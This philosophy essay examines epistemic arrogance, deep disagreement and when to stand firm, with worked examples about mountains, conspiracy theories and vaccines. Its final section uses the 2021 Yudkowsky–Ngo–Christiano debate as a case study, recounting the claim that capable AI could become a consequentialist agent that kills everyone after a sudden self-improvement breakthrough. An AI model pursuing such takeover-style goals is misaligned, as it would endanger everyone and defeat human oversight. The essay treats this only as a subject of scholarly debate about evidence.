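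Lynch, in *Epistemic Arrogance and the Value of Political Dissent*, pays more attention to what people are willing to learn. He describes epistemic arrogance as an unwillingness to regard one's worldview, or some part of it, as something that other people's knowledge or experience could improve. In one of his examples, a colleague discussing politics over coffee never interrupts and politely responds to every point, but he never changes his view, and it gradually becomes clear that he is only waiting for his turn to speak. Lynch's arrogant people can also change their minds. One man accepts a correction from an acquaintance, then restates it in his own terms and insists that he found the "real" flaw himself.

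Lynch holds that nobody can be epistemically arrogant alone on an island, because such arrogance concerns how one's views relate to other people. Tanesini disagrees, and gives the example of a scientist working alone who won't consider that he made a mistake when an experiment gives an incredible result. Roe (2023), in *Arrogance*, sides with Lynch on this point and defines arrogance as assuming a licence one is not due.

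Callahan (2025), in *Stubborn Fools and the Arrogantly Open-minded*, treats arrogance as a way of letting one's ego distract one from thinking well. An arrogant person has an inflated view of himself, and his concern for his intellectual status gets in the way of attending to the question. Callahan rejects the common idea that arrogance consists in holding beliefs too confidently or stubbornly. A gambler may be certain that the roulette wheel will come up black because it hasn't for a while, and be too drunk or confused to follow an explanation of his mistake. A woman may ignore evidence that her friend shoplifts because she struggles to think badly of her. Callahan thinks such people may be foolish or irrational without being arrogant.

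This concern can make people too ready to change their minds. Callahan's Gio grows up in a non-religious family and declares himself a Christian at college because he wants to stand out. He feels especially well placed to argue with atheists, having seen through what he learned as a child. He gives up his old belief easily because he had never thought of it as an achievement. Callahan predicts that arrogant people will defend most fiercely the beliefs they feel they worked out for themselves.

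If she is right, some psychological evidence about humility is less informative than it looks. Beebe and Matheson (2023) found that people who score higher on intellectual humility are more inclined to move towards the view of a peer who disagrees with them, but this held for only two of the three questionnaires they used. Callahan finds this unsurprising, because the questions on those two are largely about willingness to revise one's opinions. Gio would probably score well on both.

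### One stubborn speaker

Suppose Alice keeps insisting that the South Summit is the second-highest mountain. When Bob asks why, she calmly explains that height means height and that the geographers' threshold is only a convention. She accepts that she would be to blame if she had misread the figures. But she is not interested in why geographers adopted a threshold or in what Charley has learned from climbing, and she thinks about what to say next while he talks.

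On Tanesini's account, Alice is probably not arrogant, since she holds herself both accountable and answerable. Tanesini might reconsider if Alice answered without considering what Charley had said, because haughty people also fail to take objections as seriously as they deserve. Lynch would call her arrogant, since she behaves like the colleague over coffee. Callahan would want to know why Alice won't listen, because Alice might say exactly the same things out of sentimentality or arrogance. She is sentimental if she learned her list of mountains from her late father and can't bear to correct it, but arrogant if she has been correcting Bob all afternoon and hates the thought of losing to him.

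Now suppose Alice gives in at once, and the next day tells Bob how she saw through the naive idea that only height matters. Lynch would still call her arrogant, because she has taken credit for what Charley taught her. Callahan would agree if Alice was attracted by the chance to look clever. Tanesini would have less to object to, unless Alice also explained prominence to Charley.

Callahan seems right that stubbornness alone does not make someone arrogant. But her account is hard to apply in an argument, where we hear what people say and can only guess at their motives. Lynch's account has a different problem in deep disagreements. If the physicist is arrogant because he will not let the oracle's client improve his beliefs about bridges, then so is everyone who rejects a source of belief. Lynch could answer that the physicist is willing to learn from other people, such as engineers. But the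 client may be just as willing to learn from others who consult the oracle, and then the client isn't arrogant either. Tanesini's account is easier to use, because we can often observe whether a person answers questions. However, her haughty speaker must also believe that he is exempt from answering them.

### Mistaking arrogance for depth, and depth for arrogance

Bob may conclude from Alice's refusal to budge that their principles are too far apart for argument. Aberdein warns that disagreeing with an arrogant person can be as frustrating as a deep disagreement, even when a solution is close. He compares such cases to an invisible bridge, a safe path to common ground that one party refuses to use. If Bob wrongly concludes that the disagreement is deep, he will probably give up without mentioning the hump of snow near the top of Everest.

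Cain may make the opposite mistake and put a real clash of principles down to arrogance. He would then keep repeating evidence that Abel cannot recognise as a reason, and blame Abel's character each time it failed to persuade him. Aberdein does not discuss this mistake separately, but it may begin with what he calls a concealed crevasse, his counterpart to the invisible bridge. This is a disagreement that people believe they are addressing when they are really ignoring it, so any agreement they reach is likely to collapse. Cain does not see that his principles clash with Abel's, so he takes Abel's refusal to agree as arrogance.

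Arrogant people can also create concealed crevasses. Tanesini argues that constant interruption makes people timid, and that a speaker is not entitled to treat silence as agreement. If Alice shouts Bob down until he stops objecting, she may believe they have settled the question.

The most obvious test of arrogance, whether someone answers requests for reasons, is less reliable in a deep disagreement because the parties may not agree about what counts as an answer. If Cain asks why he should trust the Holy Book and Abel quotes a passage from it, Abel has tried to answer, although Cain may feel that he hasn't. Tanesini herself says it is hard to define which challenges deserve a response. It is therefore more useful to ask whether Abel treats the question as one he ought to answer. If he tries several replies and can restate Cain's objection fairly, he probably does.

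One can also check whether someone applies the same standard to both sides. Alice may fairly complain that a threshold of a hundred feet is arbitrary, but if she then refuses to say how small a hump can be and still count as a peak, she is asking the geographers for a justification that she won't give for her own rule. Abel may pass this test if he admits that the book's only support is the book itself and objects only when Cain pretends to have done better with fossils, since he is then holding Cain to the same standard as himself.

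The best evidence of arrogance comes from questions on which the parties share their principles. Suppose Alice misreads the height of the South Summit as 8,794 metres and Bob points out that the page gives 8,749. Both trust the page, so a clash of principles could not explain it if Alice angrily refused to look again. If Abel gladly accepts Cain's corrections about train times and restaurant bills but not about the age of the Earth, his principles explain his refusal better than his character does. Aberdein attributes an arrogant person's intransigence to his character rather than to the topic, so one would expect him to be intransigent on other topics too. This evidence is not conclusive, because Lynch allows that people can be arrogant about their politics or religion and nothing else.

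None of these signs proves anything about motive. Callahan describes a Christian who knows that many thoughtful people reject her religion but finds the subject so dizzying that she avoids thinking about it. She might refuse to answer questions without feeling superior to anyone. Another Christian in the same position decides, against the evidence, that everyone who disagrees is an idiot or a villain, and it is much easier to show that he is arrogant. People can also be arrogant in a deep disagreement. Even when Bob is right that Alice is arrogant, he learns nothing from this about which mountain is the second highest.

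### Persuasion in arrogant hands

When two people have run out of shared reasons, one may still change the other's mind by other means. Aberdein thinks this may sometimes be the best way forward, but he compares it to operating dangerous machinery with the safety features turned off, where the operator must watch constantly for harm. An arrogant person doesn't care about risks to others and will use any available technique to change their minds. Aberdein draws on Maura Priest, who connects arrogance with a disregard for other people's intellectual independence, shown in deception and manipulation.

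Aberdein's example of a risky technique is *moral reframing*, which means arguing for a policy by appealing to the values of its opponents. He quotes psychological research by Feinberg and Willer (2015), who found that this was more persuasive than appealing to the values of its supporters. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest for the sake of its animals might tell a patriotic audience that the forest is part of their national heritage.

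On Lynch and Silva's definition, this can count as giving someone a reason, because she recognises it from her own principles. But if the speaker cares nothing for national heritage himself, he is persuading people with an argument he thinks is unsound. He could avoid this by claiming only that *if* they value their heritage, they should protect the forest. Aberdein replies that the speaker would still be content for them to reach his conclusion through a premise he rejects, which is worse if he finds their values repugnant.

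Aberdein takes a more troubling case from the legal scholar Sherman Clark. A man opposes a new subway line on economic grounds but is tempted to hint that it will bring "thugs" from the other side of town into good neighbourhoods. The hint might win votes, but it would also strengthen the prejudice it appealed to. Clark accepts some reframing, since he thinks anyone who wants to persuade people has to work within their worldviews. But he suggests that many people might respond as well or better to nobler appeals.

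One difference between these cases is whether the speaker could admit what he is doing. When Crampton's sceptic, Juan, points out to María that her veganism conflicts with her Bible, he can tell her that he believes in neither, and the argument works just as well. The man who opposes the subway could not tell his audience that he was using a fear he considered baseless, because they would stop listening to him.

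Aberdein's own safeguard is the character of the persuader, who should be willing to listen and take seriously what the other person is trying to say. This would probably prevent some harm, but it cannot be enough, because a kind and attentive missionary may still leave someone with a belief she would reject if she understood how she acquired it. It also matters who judges the persuader's character, since people in a deep disagreement tend to think well of their own side.

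### Arrogant groups

People also accuse whole groups of arrogance. *Collective arrogance* (Roe 2023) discusses such claims about men and about socially privileged people, groups that do not make decisions together as a company or a government department does. Roe doubts that philosophers who make these claims mean that most members of the group are arrogant, which is the simplest interpretation, because they are concerned with how belonging to the group encourages arrogance.

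Miranda Fricker traces a group's vices to commitments that its members knowingly make together. This might explain the failings of a police force, but men have never jointly committed to dominating conversations. Jules Holroyd proposes instead that a group has a vice if it tends to behave in ways characteristic of that vice. Roe thinks this account fits his cases but does not explain where the tendency comes from. He attributes it to social norms, the often unwritten rules about how different people should behave, which members absorb without choosing them. A group may be arrogant because its norms encourage members to control discussions or to dismiss experiences unlike their own.

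Roe considers the objection that this still reduces the group's arrogance to that of its members. He replies that a group's norms can make it arrogant even if most of its members are not. Suppose a geographical society has a custom, passed from older members to new ones, of never answering letters from amateurs. Most members are modest and would happily explain prominence to a stranger. Alice could fairly call the society arrogant if it ignored her letter about the South Summit. But she could not infer from Charley's membership that he was arrogant, especially after he had answered all her questions.

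## A conspiracy theorist and a critic who find each other arrogant

In the argument about the South Summit, only Alice gave anyone reason to call her arrogant. In many deep disagreements, though, each side calls the other arrogant. *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust* (Barker 2023) describes two colleagues who could easily end up doing this. Connie tells Tessa about a report by scientists who, she says, bravely broke from orthodoxy, and concludes that somebody created the Covid-19 virus in a laboratory. Tessa has seen the report but thinks the claim is clearly false, because all the other scientists say it is.

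Connie grew up in a closed religious community but has since left the religion and become deeply involved in online conspiracy groups. When intention and chance could both explain an event, she prefers intention. Tessa grew up among people of many cultures and opinions and has no favourite kind of explanation, so she gives more weight to the majority of scientists than to a few dissenters. When Barker wrote, most scientists thought the virus had a natural origin. The US Department of Energy (with low confidence) and the FBI (with moderate confidence) leaned towards a laboratory leak, but neither claimed that anyone had created the virus.

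Barker explains their disagreement by the *epistemic norms* they follow, which are rules about when one ought to believe something. Suppose an event has two incompatible explanations, only one of which involves an intention. Connie's norm is to believe the one that involves an intention, while Tessa's is to believe whichever one the independent evidence makes more likely. For Barker, a disagreement is deep when two people believe opposite things because each is competently following a different norm. Unlike Lynch, he does not require them to disagree about a principle, or even to have thought of one. Connie, for example, may never have consciously thought that hidden intentions explain most things.

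### How the charge becomes mutual

Barker's colleagues exchange one remark each, and neither accuses the other of anything. Below, we trace how they might come to accuse each other of arrogance. Some of the steps come from the literature and others are a reconstruction.

1. Connie and Tessa reach opposite beliefs about the virus because they follow different norms. This is Barker's own description.
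2. When they ask each other why anyone should follow these norms, each relies on her own. Lynch holds that people can defend fundamental principles only in this way, but applying his claim to these two is a reconstruction. Connie might say that she has looked into dozens of events and found somebody behind nearly all of them, though she used her norm to decide who was behind them. Tessa might say that the explanations she accepts usually hold up, though she used independent evidence to decide whether they did. If she adds that most scientists agree with her, Connie can treat their agreement as one more thing that somebody arranged.
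3. Each woman discards the other's reasons, because they depend on a norm she rejects. All she has left is the fact that the other woman is sure of herself. This is a reconstruction, based on Lynch and Silva's account of what it takes to give someone a reason.
4. Someone who expects others to take her word but won't take theirs is claiming an exemption for herself, and on Tanesini's account this is haughty or arrogant. Lynch has himself connected circular defences with the appearance of arrogance.
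5. Nothing in steps 2 to 4 depends on which woman is speaking, so each has the same grounds for the charge. This step is also a reconstruction.

Lynch wrote in a 2020 essay that it can be rational, relative to one's own principles, to see an opponent who begs the question as dogmatic, closed-minded "and possibly even arrogant". Lavorerio (2023) quotes the essay in *Cognitive Peerhood, Epistemic Disdain, and Affective Polarisation*.

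The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4, because neither woman has asked the other to take her word for anything. Tessa relies on scientists, and Connie on a pattern she thinks anybody could see. Each hears a bare assertion only because she has rejected the other's reasons. The charge is therefore understandable, but on these grounds alone it is false. If Tessa noticed that her own defence was also circular, she would have to drop the charge or bring it against herself too.

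### Disdain and polarisation

Lavorerio thinks the trouble usually starts before anyone has tried to defend a principle. She describes *epistemic disdain*, a low opinion of someone's character as a thinker that results from disagreeing with them. It replaces what she calls *cognitive peerhood*, the attitude of assuming that one is talking to an equal and listening accordingly. We can take this attitude towards people who lack information we have, since ignorance of a specialist subject is not a vice. She argues that deep disagreement tends to destroy cognitive peerhood, even between people who argue in good faith.

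In a story she invented, a doctor tells a small child's parents that vaccines are generally safe and that the community needs them for herd immunity. The parents respect the doctor. They then learn from other parents that vaccines can, rarely, cause deadly reactions, and go back to ask whether the vaccine is safe for *their* child. The doctor assumes they haven't understood and repeats her explanation in more detail and a more condescending tone. When they still hesitate, she decides somebody has brainwashed them. They decide the medical profession ignores people's worries, perhaps because drug companies pay it to. The doctor thought she was explaining science, while the parents thought they were making a risky decision about one child. Each side blamed the other for not behaving as its own view of the conversation led it to expect.

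Her other case is a real one, from the 1970s, when a preacher called Jed Smock toured American campuses and students mocked him relentlessly. They thought he was trying to convince them and doing it badly, but he saw himself as bearing witness, mainly before God. He took the heckling as sinners' resistance to the Bible, and his belief in the Bible grew stronger. The students took his insults to women and atheists as proof that people become bigots without liberal tolerance.

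Lavorerio uses the case of Smock against Lynch. She says the students lost patience with Smock because he offered no arguments, not because his arguments were circular. But she also reports that they faulted him for refusing to argue for the authority of the Bible, which someone in his position may be unable to do without circularity. The case seems to fit Lynch's explanation about as well as hers. The vaccine story supports her better, because the parents believed what the doctor told them and only complained that she had answered a different question. But a direct answer about their child's risk might have satisfied them, so it is unclear how deep that disagreement was.

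De Ridder (2021), in *Deep Disagreements and Political Polarization*, reaches a similar conclusion from the lack of a shared framework. If two people disagree about what good evidence is and who the experts are, each has some justification, by her own standards, for thinking the other misguided or badly informed. One of them may even be right, in which case the other risks failing to recognise somebody who knows more than she does, as when a creationist dismisses everything an evolutionary biologist says.

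Both authors think that this increases polarisation. Lavorerio means *affective* polarisation, in which people increasingly dislike the other camp and like their own. She argues that deep disagreements tend to produce a kind that combines hostility with great confidence in one's own side's core beliefs. The two camps need not exist beforehand. The doctor and the parents didn't see each other as members of opposing groups when they first met, but if each starts to despise everyone who talks like the other, they will soon belong to such groups. People then become less willing to talk to the other side, and so have fewer chances to correct their low opinion of it. Lavorerio relies on one recorded case and one invented one, so she shows how this can happen but not how often it does.

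Her remedy, taken from the philosopher Quassim Cassam, is that before accusing someone of a vice, we ask why an otherwise reasonable person would think this way. By asking, Tessa might learn something about Connie's childhood and would probably think better of her, but she would still have to decide how confident to be about the virus.

### The case for giving ground

On conciliatory views, people should become less confident when they find that an epistemic peer disagrees with them. *Begging the Question Against a Peer?* (Kotilainen, 2021) notes that defenders of these views regard it as suspicious, and even arrogant, to stick to a belief without reasons independent of the original ones. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen turns this thought into a principle he calls Independence, under which I should not rely on the reasoning that led me to my own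 belief when I assess someone else's to decide whether to change mine.

Without such a rule, a person could argue that since his belief is true, anyone who denies it must be wrong, so their disagreement need not worry him. A non-expert could dismiss a whole profession in this way. Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends add 20% and split the total in their heads, as they often do, and one gets $43 and the other $45. When they checked their past disagreements with a calculator, each had been right equally often. The friend who got $43 should become much less confident, and think $45 about as likely. He should not reason that since his share is $43, the other friend must have made a mistake.

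Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference gives too much weight to what people happen to think. Suppose the evidence supports being 20% confident of some claim. One person judges it correctly and is 20% confident, while her peer misjudges it and is 80% confident. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, as if it no longer mattered who had judged the evidence well. Christensen replies that both have responded correctly to one piece of evidence, the fact that a peer disagrees, but that their beliefs are not equally rational overall, because the second person also misjudged the original evidence. So even conciliatory views allow two people to make the same concession when only one of them had made a mistake.

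Independence is harder to apply to Connie and Tessa. The two friends can consult a calculator, and Justin's *More hope for conciliationism* gives a similar example of two copy-editors whose magazine has a style guide that usually allows only one correct answer. In both cases, the parties know how reliable they are from a standard that neither disputes. To know how reliable Connie is at explaining events, Tessa needs to know which of Connie's past explanations were right, and she and Connie disagree about how to find that out.

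If Tessa sets aside only her reasoning about this virus, she can still use her norm to judge most of Connie's opinions on other events mistaken and conclude that Connie isn't her peer. Connie can do the same to Tessa. Both would technically comply with Independence, but each would be using the disputed norm to dismiss the other, which looks like the question-begging that Christensen wanted to prevent.

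Suppose instead that Tessa sets her norm aside as well. She then has no way to tell which of Connie's explanations were right, so she cannot say whether Connie's record is good or bad. In a passage that Barker quotes, Ranalli infers that people in a deep disagreement should keep trusting their own ways of thinking, because they could hardly have good enough evidence that their opponent is a peer. But on this wider reading, Tessa also has no good evidence that Connie *isn't* a peer. Christensen (2019), in *Formulating Independence*, admits that a principle of this kind is tricky to state precisely. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's original version and a replacement that leaves more room for standing firm.

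Tessa does have some evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed norm. If she has worked with Connie for years, she may know that Connie is honest, quick with figures and good at spotting mistakes that others miss. That is a good reason to treat Connie as an equal in conversation, but a weak reason to think that she has a good rule for explaining pandemics, because a clever person can apply a bad rule very carefully.

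Klemens Kappel thinks that understanding the disagreement should, if anything, reassure both women. Disagreement with a peer normally suggests that one of us has made a mistake. Once Tessa knows that she and Connie follow different norms, she can explain their disagreement without supposing that she made a mistake in following hers. This argument is convincing about such mistakes, but it does less to reassure her about the norm itself, since meeting someone who gets by with a different one may be what first makes her wonder about it.

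Barker points out that if Tessa ought to give up her norm, she ought also to give up every disputed belief that rests on it, unless she can support the belief in another way. That could be a lot of beliefs, because her norm covers any event that might or might not have been intended, which could include a plane crash, a power cut or a rise in the price of bread. If everyone had to give up beliefs this way after every deep disagreement, hardly anyone could believe much.

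Connie's obligation under Independence is clearer, because she disagrees with most virologists as well as with Tessa. If she distrusts them only because they deny that somebody made the virus, she is using her conclusion to dismiss the people who dispute it.

### Standing firm without arrogance

Pritchard (2018), in *Intellectual humility and the epistemology of disagreement*, denies that it is arrogant to remain as confident as before. He thinks the opposite view depends on a mistake about humility. Some people take humility to mean underestimating oneself, but an intellectual virtue could hardly consist in being wrong about oneself. Others take it to mean having an accurate view of one's abilities and owning one's limitations, but Pritchard imagines an exceptionally able woman who sees herself accurately and is still arrogant. She knows she makes mistakes, but also knows that she makes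 far fewer than other people, and she treats their opinions with contempt.

Pritchard prefers to define humility by how someone treats other people and the truth. Out of respect for others and concern for the truth, a humble person listens, considers the other side's reasons, looks again at her own evidence, and is willing to change her mind. She can do all this and end up just as confident as before. Pritchard argues that her re-examination was still genuine, and not just for show, if it might have revealed a flaw in her evidence and she would have revised her belief if it had. So Tessa could borrow the report, read it properly, ask Connie what impressed her about it, and still think that nobody made the virus.

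He adds that conciliatory views have their own problem, because philosophers disagree about them and so their defenders apparently ought to lose confidence in them. Christensen himself told 3:16am that he suspected he was "a bit more confident" in conciliationism than it implies he should be.

Pritchard limits his claim to *considered* beliefs, for which a person has reasons or could easily produce them. When a disagreement reveals that someone isn't sure why she believes something, he thinks it is usually wise for her to become less confident, at least until she has worked it out. Tessa and Connie have considered beliefs about the virus. But if Barker is right that people follow norms without thinking about them, neither may have a considered belief about her norm. Pritchard's argument would then defend their beliefs about the virus better than the norms they used to reach those beliefs,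 although he says in a note that he would extend his conclusion to deep disagreements.

Johnson, in *Deep Disagreement, Hinge Commitments, and Intellectual Humility*, starts from Pritchard's view that our hinge commitments do not respond to reasons. We hold them with complete certainty, so we would always be less sure of an argument against a hinge than of the hinge itself. It seems to follow that we can only be dogmatic about them. Johnson answers that we can be humble about their standing even if we cannot doubt their content. This requires us to recognise that they don't rest on reasons we could produce, and to stand by them openly, without pretending that they are ordinary opinions we might revise. Johnson says that the same conclusions apply, with suitable changes, to fundamental epistemic principles.

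Connie would show this kind of humility if she said, "I always look first for who wanted it to happen. I can't prove to you that this is the best way, and I won't pretend your next article might change my mind." Tessa might find that exasperating, but it would save them a lot of time. They could look for arguments that don't challenge the commitment, as when a supporter of abortion rights grants, for the sake of argument, a Christian's belief that God implants a soul at conception.

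Johnson considers the objection that this is just a polite form of dogmatism, and replies that a dogmatist improperly refuses to follow the evidence, whereas nobody can refuse to do what she is unable to do. That reply works only for people who cannot change, and there may be fewer of them than believe they can't. Johnson's own example is Derek Black, who grew up in a leading white nationalist family and later rejected its ideas. The change arguably began when a fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, invited him to weekly Shabbat dinners, though discussions of race eventually played a part too. Connie has already left one religion, so she should hesitate before calling any of her beliefs immovable. People might also start calling their favourite opinions hinges whenever they are losing an argument.

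### When to trust one's own norms

Barker thinks that whether to stand firm depends on the case. On his account, we learn norms by growing up among people who follow them. We notice whom they trust and what they criticise, and in time we simply see certain things as reasons. Following a norm is therefore a kind of self-trust. That trust is well founded if the norm is good and the way we learned it makes us reliably notice what it requires.

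Barker argues that meeting someone with another norm gives us reason to doubt our own if we could reasonably be expected to see theirs as a real alternative. To see it that way, we have to be able to imagine finding their reasons compelling, not just to predict what they will believe. That usually takes plenty of experience of trusting and working with people who think as they do. Barker doubts that Tessa has this experience of people like Connie, so she may keep both her norm and her belief.

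Barker contrasts the conspiracy theorist and the critic with two doctors, Empany and Evitt, who disagree about the best treatment for a patient. The guidelines favour treatment B, but the patient is worried about it. Empany's medical school taught her to give some weight to what she learns by empathising with patients, so she concludes that treatment A is better. Evitt's school taught him to go only by scientific and clinical evidence. This too is a deep disagreement by Barker's definition, but the doctors have had similar training and each can see that the other is good at the job. Barker concludes that both should doubt their norms. They would have to give up some medical opinions, but they wouldn't have to suspend judgement about nearly everything, as Tessa might.

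The verdicts seem right, but the reason for them has an odd consequence. If Tessa had a brother she loved and trusted who thought as Connie does, she might be able to imagine his point of view from the inside, and then she would have to doubt her norm. Her belief is therefore safer the less she knows about such people. By the same reasoning, a closed community could protect its members' right to stand firm by keeping them away from outsiders. Barker can reply that isolation never makes a bad norm good, and that self-trust is well founded only if the norm was already adequate. He also holds that people should defer to experts whom their own norms tell them to respect, even if they can't imagine thinking like an expert. Still, it seems wrong that Tessa should lose her right to a good norm because she got to know somebody who holds a bad one.

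### Whether equal charges mean equal merit

Johnson holds that once reasons give out, we are all equals in having groundless beliefs. Even so, the women's matching complaints don't show that Tessa's norm is no better than Connie's, because none of the five steps above depends on whether either norm is reliable. The two women would come to accuse each other in the same way if Tessa's norm were excellent and Connie's terrible, or the reverse.

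An invented example shows how different the norms can be. Connie and Tessa each try to explain a hundred events. Every event has two possible explanations, one that involves intention and one that doesn't, and exactly one of them is true. The independent evidence points to the true explanation four times out of five, whether or not that explanation involves intention. Connie always chooses the explanation that involves intention, while Tessa always follows the evidence.

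| | If 20 of the events were intended | If 90 of the events were intended |
|---|---|---|
| Connie is right about | 20 | 90 |
| Tessa is right about | 80 | 80 |
| Connie counts as intended | 100 | 100 |
| Tessa counts as intended | 32 | 74 |

Tessa does far better than Connie in a world with few plots and slightly worse in a world full of them. Neither can prove to the other which world they live in. If Tessa cites her count of 32, Connie will say that clever plotters leave false evidence, so the evidence is much less reliable about intended events than Tessa supposes. Tessa cannot refute this just by producing more evidence of the same kind.

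But the last two rows show a difference between them. Connie would count a hundred intended events even if there had been none, so her count is no evidence of how common plots are, just as Roxanne's readings were no evidence about her fuel gauge. Tessa's count goes up when there are more plots, unless the plotters hide their work very well. Her norm also lets her believe in a conspiracy when the evidence supports one, whereas Connie's never lets her accept an accident if an intention would explain the event. So Tessa could learn from her own results that plots were common, while Connie could never learn from hers that they were rare. This doesn't prove that Tessa's norm is reliable.

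Barker suggests in a note that Connie's norm was probably defective before she met Tessa, and that discovering somebody disagrees doesn't give her a right to it. On his view, only Tessa may stand firm. Connie can't use this advice as it stands, because she thinks Tessa's norm is the defective one.

Tessa could argue from everyday events. Barker describes Connie's norm as completely general, so it should apply to small events as well as pandemics. Suppose Connie's keys disappear from her desk the day after she quarrels with a colleague. Following her norm, she concludes that he took them, but then she finds them in her coat. She doesn't need Tessa's norm to see that she was wrong, because she trusts her own eyes. If this happened often enough, she would have a reason she could recognise for doubting that intentions are usually the better explanation. She might answer that important events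 are different, because powerful people have more to gain from them than a colleague has from taking her keys. But then she no longer holds the general norm, and Tessa can ask what supports the exception, as Boghossian asked why Bellarmine would let Scripture overrule his eyes only about the heavens.

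## Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano on trusting abstract theory about AI

Tessa could argue from lost keys because Connie's norm also covered small events that they could both check. In 2021, three artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers looked for similar common ground. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated in writing with Richard Ngo and then with Paul Christiano, and the institute published the transcripts. They disagreed about whether highly capable AI would be dangerous by default and how abruptly it would arrive. Yudkowsky expected it to kill everyone after a sudden breakthrough. Christiano expected years of steadily more useful AI first, and Ngo hoped that people could learn from such systems how to make later ones safe.

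### Deep ideas and messy details

Yudkowsky's forecast rests on a few very general ideas about how minds work. One is consequentialism, by which he means choosing actions for the outcomes they lead to, not the moral theory of that name. Expected utility theory is a more exact version, in which an agent weighs each outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it, and divides its resources accordingly. Yudkowsky thinks that if we train an AI until it can solve many new kinds of problem, it will probably work roughly like this. Ngo agreed that a strongly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but he doubted that the idea helps much in predicting what happens before anyone builds one.

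In the transcript of his discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo began with Yudkowsky's older idea that an AI could repeatedly redesign itself, getting better at it each time. Yudkowsky had defended this idea in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, who, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. Researchers later got powerful AI in a more boring way, by training large neural networks with huge amounts of computing power. Ngo concluded that even powerful abstractions become "messier" when applied to the real world. He thought that if someone had told us in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming, we should have put less weight on self-improvement, and that we should now put less weight on consequentialism because more surprises may be coming.

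Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed something, but explained the mistake differently. He had argued that self-improvement would take AI much further once it was already advanced. He still believed this, but something else had happened first. He compared this to a company that fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app, and so never finds out whether its plan for serving a million users would have worked. He thought his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that a forecast has the unspoken premise that nothing else will make the argument irrelevant, and that if this premise is false, the argument is wrong. Yudkowsky accepted this and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

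Yudkowsky thought another surprising revolution quite possible. He even said our last hope was that the future is often surprising, though he put the chance that a surprise would save us below 10%. But he rejected expecting a particular revolution to bring a particular benefit, which he compared to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. Ngo's argument did not depend on a particular benefit. If the argument for extinction depends on nothing important changing, any likely change makes its conclusion less certain, even if nobody can say what the change will be.

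### What had earned the theory this trust

Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky replied that its deep predictions are mostly things everyone already knows, and compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Organisms might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead, and evolutionary psychology explains why they don't, even if a critic objects that its prediction is just common sense. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that if the law stops them from making money one way, they will look for another.

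Ngo accepted that fitting past data is important evidence for a theory. But he thought people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and that making predictions that could turn out false is almost the only reliable protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to be informative in unexpected areas. He said it would be strange if a theory that supports such strong claims about things we can't yet check led to no new conclusions about things we can check.

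Yudkowsky answered that we have only two major examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings, and have already seen what both can do. He said we can either reason carefully about these two or profess humility while relying on other, unstated theories. He compared himself to a man lost in a forest, who tries to work out which way is north instead of complaining that he has no tested theory of forests. He added that the man should walk with less confidence than if he had a map. Ngo said he thought we were less lost than that, so any weakness in the theory that implied we were lost was worth discussing.

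Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion and later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, suggested that Yudkowsky and Ngo had found a "meta-crux". A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main dispute. This one was about "what sorts of conclusions one is licensed to draw from what sorts of observations", and Soares thought it might explain why Yudkowsky was so much more confident than Ngo.

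This disagreement about an epistemic principle is fairly narrow. Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed advance predictions, and that it would make him much more confident. Ngo gave some weight to explanations of what we already know. They disagreed about how much confidence such explanations can support when nothing better is available.

In the comments, John Wentworth offered a prediction that he had not seen anyone test. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, which wastes energy if they do both at once. He predicted that at any given time we could assign each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses reactions whose ingredients are worth more than their products. If a cell seemed to break this rule, he expected biologists to find that it was doing something useful they had overlooked. If they didn't, he said, that would be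 a big strike against the theory. So someone on Yudkowsky's side could at least try to give Ngo what he asked for. But even if the prediction were confirmed in bacteria, Ngo would still have to decide how far the theory applies to AI.

### Where the defences become circular

Yudkowsky came closest to a circular defence when Ngo objected that any theory can make the same kind of claim about the future as about the present. Yudkowsky said this was true only when a fallible person derived the claims incorrectly. Ngo pointed out that they were discussing whether Yudkowsky had derived his own claims correctly.

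Yudkowsky also said that much of his knowledge came from experience in applying simple generalisations to unobvious cases, and that typical members of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, had no such experience. He despaired of conveying it in an argument. He thought Ngo might have to work through a few dozen exercises to understand utility as Yudkowsky did, finding ways to take money from agents whose choices break the rules of utility theory. Other people can do these exercises, so this isn't a demand for blind faith. Someone who did them would learn how the theory works, but would still have to judge whether it applies to a large neural network. If she asked why she should trust Yudkowsky's judgement about that, he could only appeal to the same judgement.

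One commenter said of recognising when such a theory applies, "You know it when you see it." The commenter admitted that a crackpot would reason the same way, but held that someone who has a good record and finds it obvious that he isn't a crackpot has to proceed on that assumption. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but was asking what outsiders should believe when they don't have time to absorb and evaluate them. Alston allowed for the same distinction when he accepted that an argument may justify a person even if it could not reassure anyone who doubted its source.

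Ngo's principle also needs a defence. He argued from history that people cleverer than either him or Yudkowsky had badly misjudged how well their theories fitted the data. This defence is itself an explanation of past events. Ngo can use it without contradiction because he gives such explanations some weight and has far more than two cases to draw on. But he cannot also say that they have no weight when Yudkowsky uses them.

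An empiricist could go further and reject armchair arguments about AI altogether. David Hume held that we learn about cause and effect only from experience. The claim that a superintelligent machine would destroy us is about cause and effect, and nobody has any experience of such machines. The AI company Anthropic holds the milder view that theory can guide experiments, but that there are too many possible AI systems, and too many ways for them to fail, for anyone to survey by reasoning alone.

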